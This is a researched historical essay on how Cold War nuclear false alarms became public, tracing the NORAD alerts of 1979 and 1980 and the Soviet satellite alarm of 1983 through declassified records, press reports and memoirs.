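# How Cold War nuclear false alarms became public, and how many may still be unknown

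## What is a nuclear false alarm, and who learns of it at the time?

A nuclear false alarm is a report of a missile attack that is not taking place. It may start with a radar, a satellite, a computer that relays their data, or a person reading a screen. An intercontinental missile needs only about half an hour to arrive, so the United States and the Soviet Union both built networks of warning sensors during the Cold War. Both networks raised false alarms, and the public heard of some far sooner than others.

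On 9 November 1979 a large Soviet missile raid appeared on the screens of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack on North America. Defense Department officials were talking to reporters about it the next day, according to the newspaper story excerpted in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). Press reports were out by 11 November, two days after the alarm, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents. An earlier Soviet alarm seems to have taken twenty-five years to become public. On 13 January 1978 a Soviet radar station reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm went all the way up to the General Staff. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, takes this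 account from a Russian history published in 2003 and cites nothing older, though it may have appeared in print earlier.

Almost every account of the subject includes the same few alarms. In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. On 3 June 1980, and again on 6 June, a faulty chip at NORAD sent out messages with counts of missiles that did not exist. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several launches from the United States, and the duty officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket from Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget, the portable terminal that connects a Russian president to the nuclear command system. How many other alarms belong on the list depends on how far a warning must be passed on before it counts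 as a nuclear false alarm.

### The American route

After the June 1980 alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They divide it into sensors, the computers and lines that carry the sensors' data, and the command posts where officers decide what the data mean. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Radars then track the missile, within minutes if it came from a submarine off the coast, or several minutes later if it came from Soviet territory. Satellites and radars detect different physical phenomena, so each can be used to check the other.

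Four command posts monitored data from the warning sensors in 1980. NORAD's was in Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, was in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center was in the Pentagon, with an alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the coastal radars built to spot submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the result. The posts outside NORAD therefore received warning of a submarine attack by two routes, directly from the sensors and through NORAD. In June 1980 the phantom missiles appeared only on the circuit from NORAD, which helped convince officers within minutes that the data were wrong.

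When data needed explaining, the posts held one of three levels of conference call. The lowest, the Missile Display Conference, was routine. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground. In 1979, duty officers held more than 1,500 of these calls over events that threatened nobody. NORAD's commander ended a call by judging whether there was a threat to North America. If he thought there might be, a Threat Assessment Conference followed, bringing in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order the first steps to protect the forces. The highest level was the Missile Attack Conference, which included the president. Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980 that nobody had ever convened one.

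Officers did not always use the levels as intended. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference after every post had decided that the data were false. He wanted to close the incident and make sure everybody knew it was closed.

Few people at the White House were included in a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle level of alert. A notification table from February 1977, now in the National Security Archive's collection, shows that the duty officer of the White House Communications Agency joined the call, but the entry for connecting the president reads "Not Applicable". If NORAD rated the threat medium or high, the call was to become a Missile Attack Conference at once. Only then did the procedure bring in the national security adviser, with the president joining at the senior participant's request. A president could therefore sleep through a false alarm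 even when everyone followed the procedure.

### The Soviet route

Historians know less about the Soviet system, and Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is tentative about much of his description of it. A satellite alarm began at Serpukhov-15, a control centre south of Moscow. It then went to the command post of the early-warning army, which ran both the satellites and the radars, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and finally to the General Staff command post. Each centre could add its own assessment, but some alarms appear to have gone up the whole chain automatically, before people had assessed them.

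Only the General Staff could bring in the political leadership. Its duty officer would set up a call on a dedicated network, and Podvig believes that the call had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they would send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels through which a launch order could later pass. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

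A Soviet alarm could therefore go far up the chain of command without making a launch much more likely. Soviet sensors also had a narrower task than American ones. Podvig (2002) argues in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the network had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, but did not have to detect isolated launches or cover every direction, which it was never able to do.

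### Four thresholds

The number of nuclear false alarms varies greatly depending on what counts as one. A count could reasonably start from at least four points: a spurious signal at a single sensor, a conference or a report up the chain of command, an alert action by military forces, or notice to the political leadership.

The first is very broad. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an undated list on the GlobalSecurity site, says that a radar station near Riga reported powerful interference for about half an hour on 6 April 1980, and that the source turned out to be the Sun. The list gives hardly any sources, so its details may be unreliable. The case is also marginal, since the station reported noise, not missiles. But warning networks produce such reports all the time, so a count that includes them is mostly a count of physical effects such as solar interference.

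The alarm of 21 June 1978, for example, reached a conference and seems to have gone no further. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described it to Brzezinski the same day. The Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference at 4:42 p.m. and ended it at 4:49, when NORAD found a computer mistake in one radar system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, explains that a real attack was very unlikely from the start because that radar came near the end of the warning sequence, and the satellites and forward radars should have detected the missiles first. He mentions no movement of forces, but says this was the third such call of the year.

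Bomber alerts did not always coincide with Threat Assessment Conferences. On the afternoon of 6 June 1980, the NORAD fault of three days before came back. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that the alarm did not reach the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, yet some SAC bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC's duty officer had instructions at the time to alert the crews on any indication of attack, and he did not need a conference to do so. Hart and Goldwater list four Threat Assessment Conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980, and 6 June is not among them. A historian would therefore miss this alarm by counting only conferences, and the June 1978 alarm by counting only bomber alerts.

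The definition of "forces" also matters. In November 1979 fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces were also put on full alert. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force. His account is attached to a memo by Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but his account is the better evidence because he wrote it in secret, to the president, within two weeks of the event. If Brown was right, the alarm counts as an alert action only if fighters and command aircraft count as forces.

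Very few false alarms are known to have reached the top threshold, notice to the political leadership. In the best-known case, a telephone call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with a report of a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive dated the call in 2012 to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Whichever date is right, the news went no further than Brzezinski, because another call told him the alarm was false just before he was going to ring the president. Yeltsin's 1995 statement suggests that an alarm reached a head of state while it was still in progress, but Podvig thinks the circumstances are strong evidence against this.

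A single sensor's mistake can get most of the way up the chain of command in a few minutes. On 3 October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo, on the Oregon coast, mistook a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. A Threat Assessment Conference followed, according to the caption to a picture of the station in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Odom, an assistant to the national security adviser, was on that call. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Whether he counts as political leadership again depends on the definition chosen.

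Sources on Soviet alarms often disagree about which threshold an alarm crossed. The GlobalSecurity list treats September 1983 as a fault in one part of the warning system, which sent no false warning to anyone beyond it. Podvig thinks the first signal probably went automatically to the General Staff, before Petrov made his judgement. Podvig's version deserves more weight because he gives his sources and the list does not, though he too writes "it appears". He adds that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity. If so, reaching it did not by itself make an alarm exceptional.

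### Accidents, war scares and real rockets

Several kinds of event get confused with false alarms, including weapon accidents, in which something happens to the weapon itself. In one case Podvig describes, from September 1977, a Soviet crew in Kamchatka damaged a missile's fuel tanks while loading it into a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its nuclear warhead landed undamaged in the water. This was not a false alarm, because nobody had reported an attack. Podvig separates the two because a false alarm might start a chain of decisions that ends in nuclear use, while an accidental detonation, though terrible, would probably not lead to a nuclear exchange. The White House table of 1977 also separates them, with its own call, NUCFLASH, for an accidental or unexplained missile launch or nuclear detonation.

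A war scare is a period in which leaders come to fear an attack, and it can last for months without any sensor going wrong. It is most easily confused with a false alarm in accounts of 1983, when both occurred. Petrov's false alarm was over in a night. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the war scare came two months later and lasted several months, with Soviet strategic forces on alert and civil defence exercises for the population. The article is based on an American report released in October 2015, after the National Security Archive had spent twelve years trying to get it. That delay concerns the war scare, so it isn't evidence of how long Petrov's alarm stayed secret.

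Some false alarms involve real launches. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine training area near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and a conference followed. The sensors had made no mistake. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was also real. Such cases are false alarms only in the sense that someone mistook, or might have mistaken, a harmless launch for an attack, and a list of conferences will include some that can hardly be called false alarms.

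### Secret papers

Most of what historians know about the lesser American alarms comes from documents that were once classified. Officials mark a document confidential, secret or top secret to limit who may read it, and declassification removes that limit. A reviewer, often responding to a request under the Freedom of Information Act, releases the document in full, releases it with passages blacked out, or withholds it. The requester can appeal. Odom's half-page on the June 1978 conference was top secret until reviewers cleared it for release in November 2013.

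On 7 June 1980, Brown sent Carter a memo about the false alerts. The Defense Department later released it with so much removed that readers could learn there had been a third alert that spring, but not what had happened. The date of that alert, 28 May, is in a NORAD chronology that the political scientist Scott Sagan gave to the National Security Archive.

Researchers can request almost no comparable records on the Soviet side. Podvig calls the documentary evidence on accidents virtually nonexistent and relies mostly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, so a Soviet alarm usually becomes public when someone who served in the system writes or talks about it.

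## How did the American alerts of 1979 and 1980 become public?

The Pentagon announced the false alarm of 9 November 1979 that evening. The next day, the British embassy in Washington copied the announcement into a telegram to London, which is now public among Margaret Thatcher's papers, alongside letters from the Ministry of Defence (1979). The Pentagon said that at 10:50 a.m. Eastern time NORAD staff had loaded a tape simulating a missile attack, as part of a computer test. It said the tape had gone out to other commands through "possible mechanical malfunction", and that staff had corrected the error within six minutes.

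Hiding the alarm would have been difficult. Ten fighters had taken off from Oregon, Michigan and British Columbia, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left Andrews Air Force Base without him. Alarm indicators had also gone off in Britain, where the Royal Air Force ordered Phantom crews to their cockpits, but staff found the fault before the crews had climbed in. The next day, the British radar station at Fylingdales confirmed the alarm to a Sunday newspaper, the *News of the World*.

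The embassy found "a minor reference" to the alarm in the press of 10 November, a day earlier than the National Security Archive dates the first reports. Fuller stories followed in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. *Saturday November 10, 1979* (1979), a website's digest of that day's news, summarises the *Times* report. According to the digest, ten interceptors had taken off from three bases, and American missile bases had gone on a low-level alert. Later stories of a full nuclear alert may have begun with the detail about the missile bases, which Brown's secret account to Carter contradicts.

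The *Times* story excerpted by NTI also reported that officers had not thought the warning urgent enough to notify top officials. The Pentagon may have meant this to reassure, but it alarmed Moscow.

### The wrong tape

Newspapers soon gave a simpler explanation, that somebody at NORAD had put a training tape into the computer by mistake. The National Security Archive traces this version to Pentagon briefings and calls it a distortion. The Pentagon's first announcement, that data from a planned test had ended up in the wrong place, was closer to the truth. NORAD was testing its new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation appeared on the live warning display, and nobody could explain how.

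In late November a Pentagon spokesman, Thomas Ross, said that investigators had found and corrected the cause, according to a newspaper's *Cable Briefs* column. But a NORAD review board, modeled on an aircraft accident board, was still running tests and did not finish until 14 February 1980. A month later NORAD's commander sent the board's report to the Air Force chief of staff. In his covering letter, Hartinger (1980) identified the device that had failed, a message generator and recorder, but wrote that the precise failure "could not be replicated" and that human error, computer error or both could have caused it.

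Ross may only have meant that NORAD had closed the route by which test data reached the display. Brown had similarly written to Carter in November that a recurrence was no longer possible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

Test data nevertheless entered the warning system as real twice more in the week before Hartinger wrote. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar site that was not yet operating matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of memos written the next day, shows that a general was monitoring both tests. NORAD recognised each error at once and no forces reacted, so the new precautions had limited the damage, but they had not done what Brown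 promised Carter.

Some accounts of the alarm still say that a training tape was run by mistake. UPI (2019) repeated this story for the fortieth anniversary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also repeats it, and adds that nuclear bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's account contradicts the claim about the crews, and the writer may have been thinking of June 1980, when crews did go to their planes.

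### Moscow's complaint

On 13 November, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent". The Archive's 2012 account puts the visit on 14 November, the date of a State Department cable about it, but Vance (1979) reported the visit to Carter on the evening of the 13th.

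Brezhnev, evidently relying on press reports, complained that nobody had told Carter or the defence secretary about the alarm, and that the world could therefore be on the brink of a precipice without any American leader knowing. He seems to have been right about the facts. In Brown's secret account, the alarm ended at a Threat Assessment Conference, which did not include the president.

American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev was sincere. On 15 November the Soviet news agency TASS published comments similar to his private message. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that this confirmed his suspicion that the message was the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign" to exploit Carter's known feelings about nuclear weapons. He had drafted a sharp reply for that reason.

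Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviet Union had good reason to worry. In a State Department memo of 16 November 1979, he asked whether Americans wouldn't be concerned to hear that a similar false alert in the Soviet Union had sent up a dozen planes. He added that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by how complacently people handled them. He called the proposed reply to Brezhnev "kindergarten stuff" and suggested simply telling him that his concern was understandable and that the press accounts were incomplete and therefore misleading. Somebody crossed out the text of the memo, and it may never have reached Vance.

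The State Department was also worried about its allies. NATO ministers were due to decide on 12 December whether to base new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Dutch defence ministry had already asked Washington for facts because it expected a question in parliament. In late November the department sent its NATO mission a briefing, *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979). The mission was to tell allies that a few air defence aircraft had taken off, without nuclear weapons, and that no strategic nuclear unit had moved towards a higher alert. The briefing didn't mention the emergency command aircraft.

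The briefing attributes the fighters' take-off to "an alert prior to that time". The Archive, following Scott Sagan, treats this as a false claim that there had been an earlier alert. But the briefing's previous sentence describes officers recognising the data as false in less than six minutes, so the drafter may only have meant that the fighters received their orders before the six minutes were up.

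Odom's side won the argument over the reply. According to the Archive, Vance approved the harsher version by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a fairly junior official gave the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the embassy answered that it had not wanted a polemic and that its concern had been "profound and natural". The public knew about the alarm and TASS's criticism but not about this secret correspondence, which the Archive published in 2012.

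### Three alerts in ten days

The alarm of 3 June 1980 took longer to reach the newspapers. The earliest story the Archive cites, by George C. Wilson, ran in the *Washington Post* on 6 June. The fault came back that afternoon, and the Pentagon confirmed both alarms over the weekend.

NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, printed in New Zealand on 9 June, gives the Pentagon's version. Bomber crews had started some engines but not taken off, and one aircraft had left a base in Hawaii during the first alarm. Each alert had lasted three minutes before other information showed it was false. NORAD had left the faulty computer running after the first alarm to find out what was wrong with it. TASS responded that "during several minutes the world was on the brink of a nuclear war". When American reporters asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a defence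 official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Brown gave Carter a fuller account on 7 June, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD sent a continuous message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer that prepared these messages had begun randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so officers there saw nothing unusual and could not tell what their computer was sending.

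The first failure was on 28 May. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody took alert action. On 3 June Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and six minutes after the start another 2,020. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for twelve minutes and then began to show 200. By the time the duty officer was holding a conference, it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly already landed. On 6 June the command posts' displays again showed different numbers, from 6 at the Pentagon to 2,020 in Maryland.

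The public statements were partly misleading. The publicly stated three minutes was about how long officers took to recognise that the data were false, but Brown's timings show that bomber crews remained on alert for about half an hour on 3 June and for 17 minutes on 6 June. The Pentagon also told reporters that the second alarm had shown fewer missiles than the first, but in Brown's figures the largest single count was 2,020 on both days.

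The Pentagon also did not mention a failed repair in its weekend statement. NORAD's *3/6 June False Indications*, a paper from July 1980, records that technicians installed a "software trap" on 4 June to catch the error if it came back, then returned the computers to their 3 June configuration. When the error came back, Brown told Carter, the trap did not immediately identify it, and the crews started their engines again. The public explanation, that NORAD had left the computer on to study it, was therefore true, but it made NORAD look better than a full account would have.

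The entire 28 May alarm also remained secret, as did the fact that the president's emergency command aircraft had taxied into position for take-off on 3 June before the Pentagon told it to hold. Carter read about the aircraft's move on 5 June in a fact sheet, which Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown with two questions from the president. The *New York Times* did not know about the move when it ran a long story on 18 June.

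Brown wrote to Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computer system, and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that officers might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones. He proposed to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested telling the press that there was "no chance" that anyone would do anything irretrievable because of ambiguous computer data, and that starting the bombers' engines was a routine precaution that crews often practised. He may have believed this, since he had also told Carter that the safeguards were strong, but he left out his own loss of confidence in the computers.

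Most people remember the 46-cent chip as the explanation. On 14 June Gerald Dinneen, an assistant secretary of defense, told Brown that an integrated circuit was the most likely culprit, though investigators weren't certain. Dinneen briefed reporters a few days later, and the *Times* ran a headline about a 46-cent item. In July Brown reported that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

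### Congress investigates

Senator Gary Hart, who had been asking questions since the first alarm, visited NORAD in late 1979 and asked why nobody had told the president or the defence secretary in November. The officers answered that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. He also asked why NORAD was testing software on a live warning computer. They said NORAD had requested a separate test computer but been refused for "lack of funds". The officers then told the Pentagon that they had avoided discussing the connection between the new computers and the military's worldwide command network. The Archive suggests they did so because government auditors and others doubted whether that network could meet NORAD's needs.

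On 20 June 1980 John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate the June alarms. They delivered classified and public versions of their report on 9 October. The public version, in print that month, explained the alarms better than the press had. In it, Hart and Goldwater blamed the June alarms on a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. Four separate analyses had ruled out tarnish on the circuit's pins. They attributed the November alarm to the "inadvertent introduction of simulated data" and did not mention anyone loading the wrong tape.

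The senators did not think that the country had come close to nuclear war. They were more worried that a real attack might be mistaken for a false alarm. Officers had dealt well with false data, but there had been an air of confusion afterwards, and the senators wondered how the same officers would have handled a real attack that began with a burst of errors.

NORAD had already made several fixes. It could see what it was sending to the other posts, and its test message no longer resembled an attack warning. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD had also started setting up the separate test centre it had once been refused. Officials got the approvals in less than two months, instead of the usual year or more.

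The senators' own recommendations were mostly about management. Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and the senators wanted the defence secretary to study putting the system's resources under one commander and to report by March 1981. They thought the judgement about whether an attack was under way should stay separate from the decision on how to respond. They also wanted to exempt warning computers from the federal purchasing rules that also covered payroll machines. NORAD's planners had conceived the existing system in 1968, but it had come into use only in 1979.

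The published report disclosed two earlier conferences, in October 1979 and March 1980. It does not mention 28 May, the test errors of March 1980, or the emergency command aircraft taxiing at Andrews.

In 1981 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, issued its own report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* It had been studying the subject since before the June failures, and Hart and Goldwater took their diagram of the network from a review it published in March 1980. The two congressional reports documented the June alarms unusually well for events inside a nuclear command system, but the rest of the record took more than thirty years to appear.

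### What the secret papers added

The Archive's March 2012 release made public the Soviet protest, Shulman's memo and Hartinger's letter. It also revealed the alarm of 28 May, almost thirty-two years later. A release in 2020 included enough of the June papers for a detailed reconstruction. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig relies mainly on three of these papers: Brown's memo of 7 June, NORAD's talking points and a Pentagon fact sheet.

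The 2020 release includes a claim that, if true, would greatly change the history of the November alarm. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. But according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD was confident after the same eight minutes that no strategic attack was under way.

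The foundation's version is much easier to believe. Brown told Carter that officers took less than six minutes to judge correctly that the threat was false, and that a Missile Attack Conference had been unnecessary. The British Ministry of Defence recorded that NORAD called the warning a false alarm within a minute of sending it. That conference would have followed if NORAD's commander had decided that an attack was in progress, but it never took place. A "no" left out somewhere in the paperwork would explain the headline, though that is a guess. Whatever the cause, the headline is poor evidence that NORAD believed it was under attack.

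### The three o'clock call

The most famous story about these alarms did not come out in the press at the time. Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff and later became defence secretary, told it in his 1996 memoirs, as he had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski told him to make sure the bombers were taking off, and waited for confirmation. Odom called again to say that the number was 2,200, an all-out attack. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski was going to ring the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

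Gates's story ends with someone having put exercise tapes into the computer, which points to November 1979. The Archive's date of 9 November fits that, as does its 2012 blog post on Unredacted, *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States*. But the November alarm began at 10:50 in the morning in Washington. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts it shortly before nine, the equivalent time in Colorado. UPI avoided the problem by moving the whole alarm to 3 a.m.

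Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 for the call seems to be a correction. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe*, published by IPS on 29 November 2019, put the call on 9 November 1979. His text for the Arms Control Association that December is nearly the same apart from the date of the call.

June is a much better date. The alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, according to Hart and Goldwater, and by Brown's timings the conference ended 32 minutes later, just before three. The other known conferences of those two years don't fit. The one in March 1980 started at 9:32 p.m., and the one on 3 October 1979, though at four in the morning, was about a single missile. Brzezinski also evidently slept through the October conference. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told him afterwards that the duty officer should technically have opened a different kind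 of call, which would have included him.

The missile numbers fit June fairly well too. Strategic Air Command's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and then 2,020 from the radar network, a total close to Brzezinski's 2,200. However, Odom would have got his information from the Pentagon, where the display showed only 200 and then 220.

It is unclear whether the call happened as Brzezinski told it. Odom was certainly listening that night, because the 2020 release quotes him on the conference of 3 June: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If the note was for Brzezinski, this would be an odd thing to tell him after waking him three times with news of a nuclear war. On 6 June, Odom wrote to Brzezinski about the second alarm and referred to the "conference call in the early morning of June 3" without hinting that the two of them had shared the experience. The fact sheet Carter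 read on 5 June does not mention a call to his national security adviser either. None of this proves much, since Odom and Brzezinski could have talked about it in person, and the Pentagon drafter of the fact sheet might not have known about the call.

The order of events is a bigger problem for the story. The Threat Assessment Conference on 3 June was held only to close the incident. If Odom first heard of the alarm when he joined the conference, he was talking to people who did not believe an attack was under way. It's hard to see how he could then have confirmed to Brzezinski that 2,200 missiles were coming. Someone might have called him earlier, during the confused minutes when the numbers were changing, but no released document shows this.

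Most likely, Odom did ring Brzezinski in the early hours of 3 June, and the story became more dramatic as people retold it. The tape at the end of the story comes from the November alarm, and some of the dread may come from Odom's own four o'clock call the previous October. In 2012 the Archive thought that the Pentagon had misled the *New York Times* in November 1979 by saying that the warning had not reached top officials, because Brzezinski had supposedly received it. If the call came in June, there is no longer any evidence that the November warning reached him, which removes the reason for that suspicion.

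## When did the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 become known?

The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 became public a little over nine years later, on 10 December 1992, when *Pravda* printed a long interview with General Yuri Votintsev. Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile and space defence troops from 1967 until he retired in 1986, described the alarm and named the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. An English version appeared on 31 March 1993 in *Central Eurasia Military Affairs*, a collection of articles from the former Soviet press issued by JPRS, an American government translation service. Many accounts, including Wikipedia's, wrongly date the disclosure to 1998, when Votintsev published his memoirs.

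The alarm sounded shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the warning satellites. Tensions were already high because the Soviet Air Force had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks before. The computer reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), an article based mainly on a book by the journalist David Hoffman, Petrov had ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real. He knew the system well because he was deputy head of the department that worked on its algorithms and took regular shifts in the control room to stay familiar with how it behaved.

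Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's picture showed no sign of a launch. Petrov reported to the next command post that the alarm was false. According to Podvig, he later explained that an attack out of the blue was unlikely, that a real one would not consist of a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier, had not yet proved reliable. Russia Matters adds that the ground radars showed nothing.

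### An anecdote in Pravda

Votintsev doesn't seem to have considered the alarm his main news. Most of the interview is about how his troops were formed, who designed their equipment and what the failures cost. Near the end, he said that his opinions came from experience and gave the alarm as an example. He said satellite data had produced "false information on a massive missile launch" from the United States, and Petrov, "a real professional", had quickly seen that it was wrong.

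When the interviewer asked whether peace had hung by a thread, Votintsev said this was "not quite right", though he called the incident extremely serious. He explained that satellites alone could support only a report of a launch, and that a report of an attack needed confirmation by radar. The English text calls these radars "over-the-horizon", which is probably a mistranslation. Over-the-horizon radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect very distant launches, and Votintsev says in the same interview that the military never accepted them into service. The translation also uses the term for the ordinary warning radars along the Soviet border, which detect missiles once they have risen above the horizon.

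If he meant the border radars, they might not have been able to confirm or contradict a satellite alarm for about 15 minutes. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, put the warning time at up to 15 minutes for these radars and perhaps 30 for satellites.

Votintsev may have told the story before *Pravda* interviewed him. *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Pozdeev, 2019), a centenary book about the general, reproduces a conversation in which he describes the alarm to a journalist from the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* and names "S. Petrov". An editorial note dates the conversation to 1990, but the book gives no publication date for it, and parts of the text read as though the Soviet Union no longer existed. Votintsev also thanked *Pravda* for the chance to talk about his troops in the open press for the first time. He would hardly have said that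 if *Krasnaya Zvezda* had already printed the conversation, so December 1992 remains the earliest secure date.

The Russian *Military-Historical Journal* then published the memoirs in 1993 over four issues, numbers 8 to 11. Their title means "Unknown Troops of a Vanished Superpower", which is nearly the same as the earlier *Pravda* headline. Podvig cites the memoirs for the official investigation of the alarm and its finding that the software had misread a signal in difficult light. He relies on Hoffman for what Petrov did in the control room.

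It isn't clear where the date 1998 came from. It may mark the time when the story began to reach a wider public. The German press and a German activist, Karl Schumacher, took it up, and in 1999 Hoffman wrote about Petrov in the *Washington Post*. A writer who first came across the story then could easily have assumed that the general's memoirs were new. This is only a guess, and the date may just be a mistake that others copied. Russia Matters dates the disclosure to the early 1990s, so not every source repeats the error.

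It is also unclear whether any Western specialist used the interview between 1993 and 1997. Anyone who studied the Russian military could have read the translation, but few people outside the Soviet forces knew of the false alarm or had any reason to ask about it. It takes up about a column of an issue that also describes the T-80 tank. Votintsev also made claims in the interview that may have seemed like bigger news. He said that Soviet leaders had insisted on building a large radar near Yeniseysk, in Siberia, although its position obviously violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and that the defence minister had threatened to dismiss any air defence officer who still objected. The US government had protested about that radar while it was being built.

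Secrecy explains the first nine years of silence, but not the next six or so, when the story was in a national newspaper, a historical journal and an American government publication and hardly anyone seems to have noticed.

### July or September?

Votintsev dated the alarm to July 1983, both in *Pravda* and in the conversation with *Krasnaya Zvezda*. A semi-official Russian history of the warning forces also puts it in July, but it came out ten years after his memoirs and may have taken the date from them. Petrov's date, 26 September, has become standard, and some physical evidence supports it.

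Forden and colleagues reconstructed the view from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch. It was almost 32,000 kilometres up, close to the highest point of its orbit, and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. The designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the natural background light. But just as the alarm went off, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom and on into space would have met the sun. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight into sensors designed to detect the glow of rocket exhaust. One cloud after another reflected the light, and the computer counted each as a launch.

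This alignment occurs near the autumn equinox, so a July date is hard to accept. Forden and colleagues assumed the September date, and they present the role of the clouds as a guess. Still, a wrong date would be unlikely to produce such a good explanation. Votintsev also blamed the sun, but he gave two different explanations. He told *Pravda* that the onboard computer had failed as the satellite passed from sunlight into shade, and told the other journalist that the program was not ready for increased solar activity.

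There may also have been two alarms. Viktor Ivantsov, who designed a warning radar called Daryal, recalls in Pozdeev's book that he was on a fishing trip near a radar site in Azerbaijan in the summer of 1983 when a messenger ordered him back to Moscow because the warning system had given a false alarm. Ivantsov remembers a different chairman of the investigating commission (a deputy defence minister named Shabanov) and a different cause (a mismatch between new pieces of equipment). Votintsev could have given Petrov's alarm the date of this one. But Ivantsov's date is also doubtful. He says that the Daryal at Pechora, in the far north, was already on duty that summer, whereas Votintsev writes that the first of these radars went on duty in 1984.

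### The investigation

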